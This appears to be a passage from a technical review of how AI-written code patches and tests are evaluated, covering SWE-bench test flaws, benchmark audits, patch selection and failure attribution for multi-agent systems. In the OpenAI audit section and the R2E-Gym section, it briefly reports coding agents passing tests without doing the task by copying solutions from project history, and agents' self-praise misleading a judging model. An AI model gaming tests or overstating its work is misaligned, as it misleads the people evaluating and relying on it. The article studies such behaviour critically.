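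The three scores hardly agree with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance level, agreement between the two model-based scores was 0.20 for identifying false alarms and 0.12 for identifying bugs. Some of that agreement is unsurprising, because Llama 3.3 contributes to both. Agreement between the rule-based score and either model-based score was around zero or slightly below.

Becker and colleagues suggest that each score measures something the others do not. But scores assigned at random would disagree in the same way, so this interpretation needs separate evidence that the scores measure anything.

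The researchers compared the scores with the decisions of human reviewers. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) explains that an engineer at Meta revises a change until reviewers accept it and it "lands" in the shared code, or else abandons it. If the scores are informative, they should indicate a bug more often for changes that people did not accept. All three scores did so to a statistically significant degree for tests from the dodgy-diff method, but none did for tests from the intent-aware method. For the intent-aware tests, the median rating did indicate false alarms more often for accepted changes.

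Llama's yes-or-no score indicated a bug in 61% of the failures on abandoned changes and 38% of those on changes that had landed. For the median rating, the figures were 23% and 10%. The scores therefore help somewhat to distinguish the two groups, but relying on the yes-or-no score alone would have flagged many failures on changes that engineers had accepted. Human acceptance is also a poor stand-in for ground truth, since accepted changes can contain bugs and engineers abandon changes for many other reasons. These results don't support a conclusion as strong as Becker and colleagues' "strong agreement with human labels".

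The filter reduced how much people had to read. Of 600 weak catches that engineers also examined by hand, the model-based scores classified about 70% as false alarms clear enough to skip. More than 98% of these classifications were correct.

Becker and colleagues warn against relying on that percentage, because almost all weak catches are false alarms anyway. If 10 of the 600 had been real bugs, a filter that discarded 420 at random would have been right about 98% of those it discarded, but would still have lost about seven of the ten bugs. They believe that their filter lost none, but they don't report the number of real bugs among the 600, which is needed to calculate its recall.

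Work at another company suggests that such filters can keep most of the real bugs. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested language models on bug warnings from Tencent, a Chinese technology company. The warnings came from tools that check code without running it. The best methods combined the models with conventional program analysis and removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms while keeping recall high. Deciding whether an engineer intended a change is probably harder, because the Tencent warnings concern specific faults, such as division by zero, for which the code contains most of the evidence.

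### Forty-one messages and eight bugs

Between mid-September and the end of October 2025, Becker and colleagues contacted 41 engineers about weak catches that a person had selected as worth reporting. They sent each engineer a short description of how the program's behaviour had changed, without any test code, and asked whether the change was intended. Eight engineers confirmed a bug. After a detailed analysis, Becker and colleagues concluded that four of the eight would have caused serious failures.

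Eight out of 41 is 19.5%, but the sample is small. With p = 8/41, n = 41 and z = 1.96, a standard 95% interval for a proportion (the Wilson interval) is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

which runs from about 10% to 34%. The same formula puts the share of serious bugs among those found anywhere between about 22% and 78%. Becker and colleagues compare their result with the 5% to 20% of bugs that are usually serious, and take it as a sign that selecting risky changes works. That is plausible, but eight bugs are not many to go on, as they acknowledge. One passage in their paper even counts seven bugs instead of eight.

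The interval also covers only the uncertainty from chance. Becker and colleagues picked the 41 most promising weak catches rather than a random sample, so 19.5% is the precision of the system and the people who selected from its output combined. The system's precision alone would presumably be lower. Engineers made the final judgment on their own changes, and some may have called a bug intended because they didn't look closely enough.

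About four out of five messages were false alarms. Becker and colleagues argue that this is a negligible burden, because engineers reported needing only a few minutes to dismiss one. The messages arrive while the engineer still remembers the change, and the system favours questions that are easy to answer. An engineer can tell almost at once whether an expression should now be false instead of true. It takes much longer to decide whether the items in a large data structure may appear in a different order, so the system needs stronger evidence before asking.

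The claim holds up reasonably well even on less favourable assumptions. At a precision of p, there are (1 − p)/p false alarms for every real bug, which is about four at 19.5% and between two and nine across the interval. At five minutes each, the false alarms take between 10 and 45 minutes per real bug. Inspecting a warning by hand took 10 to 20 minutes at Tencent. At 20 minutes each, the false alarms would take at most about three hours per real bug, which seems worth spending if half the bugs are serious.

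This calculation leaves out computing costs and the work of screening the weak catches. Up to four engineers examined the 600 weak catches and checked each other's assessments, so they probably spent far more time on false alarms than the engineers who received a message. Becker and colleagues hope that the system will eventually send messages without human selection. That would save this work but probably lower the precision, and engineers who get many more false alarms may stop answering carefully.

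All these results come from Meta's evaluation of its own system. The people who built the system chose whom to contact and judged how serious the bugs were. Meta (2026) claims in its public account of the method that the tests "only require human review when a bug is actually caught", but 33 engineers had to dismiss a false alarm. The account includes no new figures for bugs found.

Meta's figures don't include recall. The intent-aware method reported nothing for 92% of the changes it wrote tests for, and nobody counted how many of those changes later turned out to have a bug. The figures also leave out the changes that the first step didn't select. Meta could estimate recall by running the system on old changes that are known to have caused failures, which would at least show how many of those it catches.

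Pradel measured part of this with Testora, a system he built to check pull requests in four open-source Python projects. It resembles the dodgy-diff method. A model writes short test programs that use the changed code, Testora runs them on the old and new versions, and a model then judges whether any difference in output was intended. When this model called a difference unintended, it was right 58% of the time, and it recognised 60% of the unintended differences that the tests exposed. The recall for all bugs must be lower, because many bugs never show up in the tests.

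Testora found real bugs that the projects had missed. Pradel reported 13 regressions to the developers, who confirmed 10 and had not decided on the other 3. This rate is better than Meta's, but Pradel could study the findings before choosing which to report, and he had no deadline because most of the changes had been merged long before.

Neither system can catch bugs in new features, because a test has to pass on the old version, or at least run on it, and the old version doesn't have the new feature. Harman and colleagues also want catching tests for such bugs, but the old version can't serve as a reference for them, so the model would have to work out from the description alone what the feature should do.

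## Generated tests that judge code written by AI

At Meta, an engineer made the final decision about whether a failing test had caught a bug. Researchers who measure how well AI agents repair software have thousands of patches (proposed code changes) to grade, so they usually rely on a fixed set of tests.

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark from 2023, uses tests to judge patches written by AI agents. Each task is based on a problem that someone reported to one of 12 open-source Python projects and that the project later fixed. The agent receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. The patch is then checked with two groups of tests, as OpenAI explains in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second group passes both before and after the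 fix, so a failure there shows that the patch has broken something else. SWE-bench accepts a patch only if it passes every test in both groups, and the agent sees none of them.

The project's developers wrote the tests to check their own repair, the "gold patch", but SWE-bench uses them to judge every other repair too.

### Thin tests and over-strict tests

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the plotting library seaborn. The task was to make its curve-fitting function, PolyFit, handle missing values. One agent's patch removes missing values from the x and y lists separately, and stops with an error if the two lists then differ in length.

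SWE-bench accepted a curve-fitting patch that removes missing values from the x and y lists separately. For example, the data might contain the points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), plus a fourth with missing values. If the fourth point has neither an x nor a y, both lists lose one entry and the patch fits the right curve. If it lacks only the x, three x values remain for four y values and the patch stops with an error. The project's test was too limited to catch this error because it covered only points that lack both values.

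Tests can also be too strict. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the agent had to make diagrams of a program show its type hints, which are notes on what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the gold patch added but the task description doesn't mention. A patch that produces correct diagrams but gives the function another name therefore fails before the tests check any diagrams.

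Adding tests helps with only one of these faults. Let A(T) be the set of patches that pass every test in T. If T′ contains all of T and some new tests, then

A(T′) ⊆ A(T).

New tests can turn an acceptance into a rejection but never the reverse. They may catch the faulty PolyFit patch, but the good pylint patch will still be rejected until the over-strict test is loosened or removed. New tests that are too strict will also reject more good patches. Adding tests can therefore raise both recall (the share of wrong patches caught) and the false-alarm rate (the share of good patches rejected).

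### Re-grading accepted patches

UTBoost looks for thin tests by re-examining patches that SWE-bench has already accepted:

1. GPT-4o reads the problem report, the original tests and an outline of the project, and narrows down where new tests belong, first to files, then to functions, then to lines.
2. It writes new tests, sampling 61 answers per task, most of them at settings that make its output more varied.
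3. UTBoost runs the new tests on the program with the gold patch and on the program with each accepted patch.
4. If the results differ, it flags the task as suspicious.
5. Two of the researchers read the tests and patches and agree on whether the original tests were too thin.

The gold patch serves as the reference answer, and no model judges the results. But a difference from the gold patch isn't necessarily a fault, since two good repairs can differ in anything the report leaves open, such as the wording of an error message. The human review in step 5 is therefore needed to protect good patches from over-strict new tests. Yu, Zhu and colleagues don't report how often the two reviewers disagreed at first, or how many good patches the new tests reject.

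The researchers applied UTBoost to two subsets of SWE-bench: Lite, which is smaller and cheaper to run, and Verified, which software developers had checked by hand.

| | Lite | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 300 | 500 |
| Tasks with thin tests | 23 | 26 |
| Accepted patches for those tasks | 599 | 584 |
| Of these, wrong according to the new tests | 170 (28.4%) | 92 (15.7%) |
| Wrong after a correction to the log reader | 64 | 79 |
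| Wrong for either reason | 176 | 169 |
| Leaderboard places changed | 18 of 44 | 11 of 45 |

Some tasks are in both subsets, so 36 different tasks have thin tests. The two totals of wrong patches add up to 345, the figure in the paper's abstract, but the model's tests account for only 262. The other 83 are due solely to errors in the log reader, the program that extracts test results from a test run's output. It misread entries that ran over two lines and, in one case, mistook the phrase "Regression for #9362" for a test name. These errors caused nearly half of the corrections on Verified.

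The effect on scores was small. Amazon's agent, which had led Verified, fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and now ties for first with the agent devlo, which fell from 54.2%. Rankings changed mostly because the scores were so close together.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues point out that the 93 developers who reviewed Verified overlooked tests that checked too little. The criticism is a little unfair, because OpenAI organised the review mainly to remove vague descriptions and tests that reject good solutions.

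*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later system that shares two researchers with UTBoost, found far more to correct. A model writes altered versions of the gold patch (the reference solution) that pass the existing tests but should be wrong, then writes tests to catch them. The new tests strengthened 50.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously accepted patches (19.8%) from the top 30 agents. The leader's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. *SWE-ABS* reports that UTBoost strengthened only 10 tasks in Verified, while UTBoost's own paper reports 26.

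If the new tests are too strict, some of the fifth of accepted patches that they reject may be correct. To limit this, SWE-ABS uses a model to find new tests that are tied to details of the gold patch and make them more general. Later, three models vote on whether each mutant behaves the same as the gold patch, and if an equivalent mutant fails a test, a model loosens that test. This is better than only adding tests, but it relies on models to recognise equivalent programs, which Meta's model did badly in 2024.

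In one example from Yu, Cao and colleagues, the task was to change how the web framework Django passes a password to the database PostgreSQL. The gold patch converts the password to text first. 25 accepted patches don't, so they fail if the password is, say, an integer. The researchers don't mention such passwords in their summary of the task, so developers could disagree about whether this is a real bug that the old tests missed or a requirement that nobody had set.

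*Probe to Generate* (2026), another system for extending the tests in Verified, also uses a model to propose faulty variants and tests, and runs programs to determine which of them to keep.

### OpenAI's two audits

UTBoost starts from accepted patches, so it can't find a test that wrongly rejects a correct patch. OpenAI's February 2026 audit instead started from the 138 problems in Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported.

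OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems had tests that reject correct solutions. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests enforced details of the implementation, as in the pylint task. In 18.8%, they checked for functions that the description didn't ask for. One such task came from a repair that fixed three issues in the mathematics library SymPy. The tests covered all three, though the description mentioned only one. Another 5.1% had other faults.

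OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, picking ones that a capable model kept failing, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, and nobody audited the other 362 in this way.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as nearly impossible. One required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description didn't call for, and the model's reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from Django's release notes. Passing an over-strict test can therefore be a sign that a model saw the solution in training. Agents also sometimes pass tests without doing the task. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some copied solutions from a project's history.

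OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which models did much more of the work. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286. Two reviews of these followed:

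- Agents that could run tests and inspect the project investigated each task several times. A researcher read their summaries and made the final judgement. This review marked 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the 731.
- Five engineers reviewed each task. They first formed their own opinion and could then consult the automated analysis. This review marked 249 as broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI's own estimate of about 30% lies between these two results. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so neither count includes any broken tasks among the other 445. The engineers could see the automated analysis, so their agreement with it is weaker evidence than five fully independent opinions would be.

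Most of the difference between the two reviews comes from thin tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Without thin tests, the totals would be roughly 25% and 23%. The difference would make sense if the investigation relied heavily on failed attempts, because thin tests don't produce any.

In the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, one person audited the whole benchmark and estimated that 15% to 24% of its tasks are unsolvable. That range covers ambiguous tasks and over-strict tests but not thin tests, so it should be compared with the totals that exclude thin tests. Its upper end is close to those totals.

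### Errors in both directions

The developers' tests in these benchmarks are flawed, but tests written by models may be worse. Checking this requires running the models' tests on many correct and many incorrect patches. For *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 82,579 agent-written patches for 619 tasks. About a third of the patches were correct. They then asked models to write tests for each task and ran those tests on all of the task's patches.

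| Model | Tests fail on the old code and pass on the gold patch | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | No error on the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |

The last column is a very strict measure because a single misjudged patch counts as failure, and a task has 45 correct and 89 wrong patches on average. The differences between the three models in that column could be due to chance.

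The second and third percentages matter more for everyday use. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests catch most wrong patches but fail to accept half of the correct ones. Suppose an agent gets four out of five patches right and these tests screen its work. With p = 0.2, r = 0.886 and f = 0.498, the formula for precision gives 31%, so more than two thirds of the rejected patches would be correct. (Some runs produced no verdict, and this calculation counts those on correct patches as rejections.) Tests from the older Claude Opus 4.8 were more balanced, rejecting 74% of wrong patches and accepting 76% of correct ones.

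The same set of tests can accept incorrect code and reject correct code. One task for the web server Caddy involved a setting that should accept several network addresses. The official tests check the order of the addresses, but GPT-5.6 Sol's test did not, so it accepted a patch labelled incorrect. It also required an error message when the setting is empty, so it rejected a correct patch.

Lu and colleagues note that the problem report specified neither behaviour, so the "wrong" patch may be wrong only because the official tests are stricter than the report. This difficulty affects the whole study, because its ground truth comes from official tests and 342 of its tasks come from SWE-bench Pro. The researchers did use a model to screen out tasks with poor official tests, and checked the results by hand. They also removed tasks for which models wrote adequate tests too easily, so the figures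 are probably worse than they would be on ordinary tasks.

### Choosing among candidate patches

A test that rejects many good patches can still be useful when the task is to choose the best of several. An agent can write a dozen patches for the same problem. A selector only has to rank them, and a test that rejects them all doesn't change the ranking.

Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, compared two kinds of selector on SWE-bench Verified, each choosing from 26 patches that an agent wrote per problem. A single attempt solved 34.4% of the problems. A perfect selector would have solved 64.4%, the share for which at least one of the 26 patches was right.

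The first selector runs test scripts that an agent writes for the problem. The patches that do best on the project's existing tests get one point for each new test they pass. The second selector is a model that reads the patch and the trajectory (the agent's thoughts, its commands and their results) without running tests. It is trained to answer yes or no to whether an attempt succeeded, and its score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

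Choosing patches by tests solved 43.7% of the problems, and choosing them by reading solved 42.8%. Combining the two methods solved 51.0%. The combined method keeps only the patches with the highest reading scores, then ranks those by the sum of their test and reading scores. Test scores are whole numbers and reading scores lie between 0 and 1, so the reading score mainly breaks ties in this second step.

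Patches often tied because, for most problems, fewer than a fifth of the generated tests distinguished the best-ranked correct patches from the wrong ones. A few tests were "toxic", passing wrong patches and failing correct ones. Existing tests also accounted for much of the combination's success, since it still solved 47.4% of the problems without any generated tests.

The reading model had a different weakness. When it wrongly approved a patch, it had attended most to passages in which the agent praised its own work, such as "The fix works." Jain and colleagues conclude that the model relies heavily on such thoughts, but it may rely on them less than they claim. A version trained without the thoughts still solved 41.4%, while one that saw only the patch solved 37.6%. Much of the benefit of seeing the trajectory therefore seems to have come from the commands and their results, which are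 evidence from running programs.

In newer studies, judging a patch by reading it often works better than running generated tests. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had an agent explore the project and write a weighted checklist, with items such as meeting a stated requirement and leaving unrelated files alone. A second model checks the patch against the list without running it. *SWE-World* (2026) trains a model to predict the report that a test run would produce. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses a model to choose among patches from three different models.

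| Study and source of patches | Patches per problem | Average or single attempt | Chosen by generated tests | Chosen by reading | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 26 | 34.4% | 43.7% | 42.8% | 64.4% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | 16 | 22.6% | 33.6% | 40.6% | 51.4% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder | 16 | 39.6% | 49.0% | 54.2% | 65.6% |
| *SWE-World* | 8 | 55.0% | not reported | 68.2% | not reported |
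| *LLM-as-a-Verifier* | 3 | 76.1% | not reported | 78.2% | 84.4% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the patches come from different models. Raghavendra and colleagues also scored patches only on newly written tests, without the existing tests that helped so much in R2E-Gym. Their result is therefore evidence against using generated tests alone, but it provides little evidence about combining them with existing tests. That combination is still in use, and *LatentSift* (2026) builds on it and tries to make it more efficient.

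With stronger models, there is less to gain. The selector in the last row achieved a quarter of the possible improvement and beat the best of the three models by only 1.4 percentage points, or seven problems.

All these studies count a patch as correct if it passes the official tests, so a selector is penalized for rejecting a bad patch that incomplete tests missed. Raghavendra and colleagues examined such disagreements on 100 problems. Where a patch passed the tests but scored low on the checklist, GPT-5 classified 54% of the objections as useful, for instance because the patch had missed the root cause. But GPT-5 had also applied the checklist, so it was judging its own objections.

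Other selectors use agreement among the patches. In *A Single Patch Is Not Enough*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) break patches into small edits and use fixed rules to build a final patch from the evidence the patches share. Their method solved 426 of the 500 problems in Verified, more than any test-based or model-based selector they tried on the same patches.

*TEX* (Gokul, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement to improve the tests as well. Four agents each write a test and a patch, and the system runs every test on every patch. A test that fails on all four patches may be too strict, and a patch that fails most of the tests is probably wrong. The agents see these results and revise their work, for three rounds in all. The system then considers only the tests that fail on the old code and picks the one that passes on the most patches.

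The share of tests that failed on the old code and passed on the gold patch rose from 77.4% to 86.4%, at 12 times the cost of a single agent. The share of correct patches rose only from 57.8% to 59.8%. The 86.4% also doesn't measure how well the tests work on other patches, and GPT-5.6 Sol's tests did very poorly on those in SWEPatchTest.

Picking the test that passes most often should help against over-strict tests, but it also favours tests that check little. If all four patches ignore points that lack only an x value, a test that includes such a point fails on all of them, and a test without one is picked instead. Gokul and colleagues acknowledge that when every agent misses the same kind of bug, running their tests on each other's patches gives them no information to correct it.

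## Finding the step at which a group of agents failed

A failed test shows that an agent's work is wrong, but not which of its decisions made it wrong. Finding that decision is harder when several agents share a task, because one agent's mistake may only become visible many steps later, when another agent uses the result. Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step that caused the failure. Developers need it to decide which part of a system to improve, and they have mostly done it by reading trajectories themselves.

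Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned the task into a benchmark called Who&When. They call a mistake a decisive error if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Let Z(τ) be 1 if trajectory τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the trajectory that results from correcting the mistake at step t. A failed trajectory can contain several decisive errors, and the benchmark asks for the earliest:

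t* = min{t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0}.

Suppose a group of agents has to work out what two adults and one child pay at a museum.

1. A planner asks a searcher for the ticket prices.
2. The searcher correctly reports €12 for adults and €5 for children, but adds that the museum closes on Mondays, when it actually closes on Tuesdays.
3. A calculator counts two children instead of one and gets €34.
4. The planner gives €34 as the answer. The right answer is €29.

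Correcting the closing day leaves the answer at €34, so the searcher's mistake isn't decisive. Correcting the calculation gives the planner the right total to pass on, so the decisive error is at step 3 and the calculator is the responsible agent. Changing the total at step 4 would also correct the answer, which is why the definition has to specify the earliest step.

In their definition, Zhang and colleagues write that the actions after the correction are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would make the closing day decisive too, because whoever corrected it would also correct the later calculation. The definition works only if the correction alone causes the later steps to change. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the system itself continue from the corrected step, but agents behave differently from run to run, so the same correction may lead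 to success in one run and failure in another.

### The first results

Who&When contains 184 annotated failures from 127 systems. An algorithm assembled all but one of the systems, each for a particular question, and their 126 failures have at most ten steps each. The other 58 failures come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and run from 5 to 130 steps. The tasks are real-world questions that often require searching the web.

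Three experts spent about 84 hours on the labels, or nearly half an hour per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion. As described, they read and discussed the trajectories, so the ground truth is their judgement of what a correction would have done.

Zhang and colleagues then had a language model look for the decisive error in three ways:

- All at once. The model reads the whole trajectory and names an agent and a step.
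- Step by step. The model reads one more step at a time and answers whether it contains a mistake. The search ends at the first yes.
- Binary search. The model decides whether the mistake is in the first or the second half of the trajectory, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step is left.

All three methods use an LLM as a judge. With GPT-4o, reading everything at once gave the best average result for finding the agent (53.5%), and going step by step gave the best for finding the step (14.2%), although the paper's abstract credits both results to "the best method". On the generated systems, reading everything at once found the right step in about 13% of cases, while picking a step at random would have found it in 19%.

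Checking step by step works less well on long trajectories because the model has more chances to flag a sound step before it reaches the decisive error. If it wrongly flags a share f of sound steps, it reaches a decisive error at step t with probability (1 − f)^(t−1). With a false-alarm rate of 5% and the error at step 30, that probability is 23%. The search can also stop at a real but harmless mistake, such as the one about the museum's closing day. In the longest trajectories, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

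Developers usually know the right answers when they test a system on benchmark questions, but not when the system is in use. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran every test with and without the right answer. With the answer, the step-by-step method's accuracy on the generated systems rose from 15.3% to 25.5%. They state that the answer helped in every case, but their table has exceptions. On Magentic-One, the same method did slightly worse with the answer (7.0%) than without it (8.8%), a difference of about one trajectory.

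These figures are now mostly of historical interest. GPT-4o is an old model, and both the benchmarks and the methods have changed.

### Known causes and complete records

Experts who label a failure afterwards may get the cause wrong. In 2026, a team that included five of the Who&When researchers released Who&When Pro, which they made by inserting errors into successful runs, so the cause of each failure is known. It also covers runs with images and video. But inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, and *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that some runs still have more than one acceptable answer.

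Another problem is that Who&When's trajectories contain what the agents wrote but not the instructions and messages they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that this makes at least 21% of the recorded failures impossible to attribute reliably. If the calculator in the museum example had been told there were two children, whoever told it would be at fault, but the calculator's output wouldn't show that.

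TraceElephant, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, has 220 failures with the agents' inputs, the results of their tools and the code needed to run the system again. Before discussion, the annotators' agreement was 0.72 on which agent caused the failure and 0.64 on which step did, where 0 is again chance level. This is respectable, but even people with all this information often disagree about where a run went wrong.

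With the full record and the right answer to the task, an agent that could search the trajectory named the right step in 30.3% of failures. Without the inputs and the description of the system, it did so in only 17%. Chen and colleagues also let the agent rerun the system from the steps it picked as likely causes, which raised accuracy to 33.3%. When the agent wasn't given the right answer, rerunning raised accuracy only from 26.1% to 27.6%. Real runs helped less than one would expect because the model still chooses which steps to test and can miss the decisive one.

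Other systems also test a suspected cause by experiment, as Zeller recommends for ordinary programs. DoVer, described in *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026), changes an intermediate state of the run and checks whether the failure disappears.

### Methods that trace the error back

Most newer methods still rely on reading, but they break the job into parts. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) starts with a list of constraints that the run should satisfy. The system checks each step against them and records every violation with its evidence, and an LLM judge uses this record to choose the decisive step. In the museum example, one constraint might be that the number of tickets matches the question, and the calculator violated it. A developer can check a recorded violation like this without trusting the judge.

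Barke and colleagues labelled 170 failed trajectories of their own and report that AgentRx improved step accuracy by 75% on average over earlier work. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* gives the gain as 23.6 percentage points. If both figures describe the same comparison, accuracy rose from roughly 31% to 55%.

DeFA focuses on how information passes between steps. A model first draws a graph showing which earlier results each step uses. It marks steps that may break a requirement of the task, then traces where each suspected error came from and how later steps handled it. Finally, it compares the candidates, checking for each one whether a correct action was possible at that point and would have prevented the failure.

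Deng and colleagues illustrate this with a failure from Who&When, in which the agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. At step 12, the browsing agent retrieved one of the rankings, which included *Demon Slayer*. At step 16, another agent compared the two rankings and overlooked that film, and the answer at step 19 was five films instead of six. The browsing agent was not at fault, and DeFA correctly chose step 16.

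Deng and colleagues compared DeFA with seven other methods. DeepDebug is the diagnostic part of *AgentDebugX*, a debugging toolkit by Zhu, Ye and colleagues. It reads the whole trajectory, investigates suspicious parts and checks its own findings. ErrorProbe works backwards from visible symptoms, and CockpitHAT combines the diagnoses of several model analysts. The table gives the share of failures for which each method, using the model GLM-5.2, identified exactly the right step.

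| Method | Who&When, 184 failures | Who&When Pro, 300 text failures |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 17.9% | 69.7% |
| Step by step | 27.2% | 69.0% |
| Binary search | 31.5% | 64.3% |
| AgentRx | 38.6% | 68.0% |
| DeepDebug | 38.6% | 68.7% |
| CockpitHAT | 42.9% | 72.0% |
| ErrorProbe | 43.5% | 70.3% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 80.3% |

On Who&When, the more elaborate methods clearly do better than the three simple ones. On Who&When Pro, most of that advantage disappears, and AgentRx and DeepDebug do no better than a single reading. Deng and colleagues got similar results with the other two models they tried. Tracing errors back may matter less when someone has inserted a single error into a short run. Only DeFA keeps a clear lead on both benchmarks, and its own developers ran that evaluation.

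Removing the links between errors and consequences from DeFA's final comparison, while keeping all the candidate steps, reduced accuracy on Who&When from 52.7% to 40.2%. This supports the paper's explanation of why DeFA works. Long trajectories remain hard. DeFA found the exact step in only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130 steps.

When the model read the whole trajectory at once, it named the exact step in only 17.9% of the failures, but it named the right step or one directly next to it in 46.7%. It may often have found the right event and miscounted the steps, or blamed the message just before or after it. An error of one step hardly matters to a developer who is going to read that part of the trajectory anyway.

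### Methods that use a model's internal signals

An agent's mistake often looks harmless when it happens, but its consequences are easy to see. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows a run in which an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and spends the later steps trying to recover. A method that scores each step separately will tend to identify one of the failed recovery attempts as the mistake.

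Their system, SOAP, has a language model read the trajectory and uses the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading, to give each step i an error score S(i). It then passes suspicion back to earlier steps:

S̃(i) = S(i) + γB(i).

Here B(i) is a weighted average of the scores of all later steps. A later step gets more weight if the model attended more to step i when processing it. γ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets the strength of this correction. If many suspicious steps depend on the click at step 12, the score of step 12 rises even though the click looked normal.

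SOAP does not learn from labelled steps, but Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used labels on a fifth of the trajectories to choose γ and other settings. ReCast also reads internal activations, but it learns from labels. Jin and colleagues trained it on 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful trajectories.

The next table compares the step accuracy of these systems with that of current models using simple prompting. The simple-prompting figures come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). All the figures are for Who&When, but the studies tested on different parts of it, so small differences aren't meaningful.

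| Method | Model | Generated systems | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, 2025 | GPT-4o | 20% | 8% |
| Simple prompting, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% |
| Simple prompting, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% |
| SOAP | Qwen3.5-9B | 48% | 34% |
| ReCast | Qwen3.5-27B | 45% | 33% |

Better models have apparently improved accuracy at least as much as better methods have. Zheng and colleagues' percentages come from only 63 and 28 trajectories, so one Magentic-One trajectory changes a score by 3.6 points. Even so, the current models do far better than GPT-4o did. SOAP and ReCast reach similar accuracy with much smaller models, which makes them useful for checking many runs cheaply.

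Zheng and colleagues also found that small models' activations contain more information about the failure than their answers do. On the generated systems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model named the right step in 12.7% of cases, while a simple classifier trained on the model's activations found it in 47.6%. Unlike the model, the classifier had learned from labelled failures, which may explain part of the difference.

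On Who&When Pro, ReCast reached 91.4% after training on other tasks from the same benchmark. It is hard to tell how much of this score comes from skill at finding causes and how much from familiarity with how the benchmark inserts errors. The score also can't be compared directly with DeFA's 80.3%. In Jin and colleagues' tests on Who&When Pro, the all-at-once method scored between 21% and 33%, depending on the model, while Deng and colleagues measured 68% to 72% for a method of the same name. The two studies used different models and different selections of trajectories.

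### Is there a single cause?

Reasonable definitions of responsibility can lead to different answers for the same failure, although all these scores assume that there is only one right answer. Suppose the museum system also had a checker that approved the faulty calculation. The calculator is still responsible by Zhang and colleagues' definition, because its error came first. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, because they define the decisive step as the point at which failure becomes inevitable, and the run could still have succeeded until the checker overlooked the mistake. A developer would therefore examine different parts of the system depending on the definition used.

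Real trajectories often contain several errors. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, counted the marked errors in TRAIL, another set of annotated trajectories. Of its 143 trajectories, 81% had more than one, and the average was four.

Naagarajan and Streif also used replay to measure how often failures contain a decisive step. They studied customer-service agents that change records in an airline's or a shop's database. They defined the decisive step strictly, as the first change after which the correct actions can no longer produce the right database. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) contained such a step. In the others, the agent gave up or handed the customer to a human while the goal was still within reach. Across all the agents and benchmarks they examined, the share of failures with a decisive step ranged from 0%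 to 87%.

When a benchmark uses a convention to decide which step to blame, a model's score partly measures whether it follows that convention. In one set of airline failures, a Mistral model agreed with the labels in 41% of cases. After Naagarajan and Streif told it that when an agent gives up, the run counts as failing at that point, it agreed in 85%. A convention may still be good enough as long as everyone knows what it is. Blaming the earliest error is useful because repairing it may make later repairs unnecessary, and blaming the checker is useful because it shows which safeguard failed.

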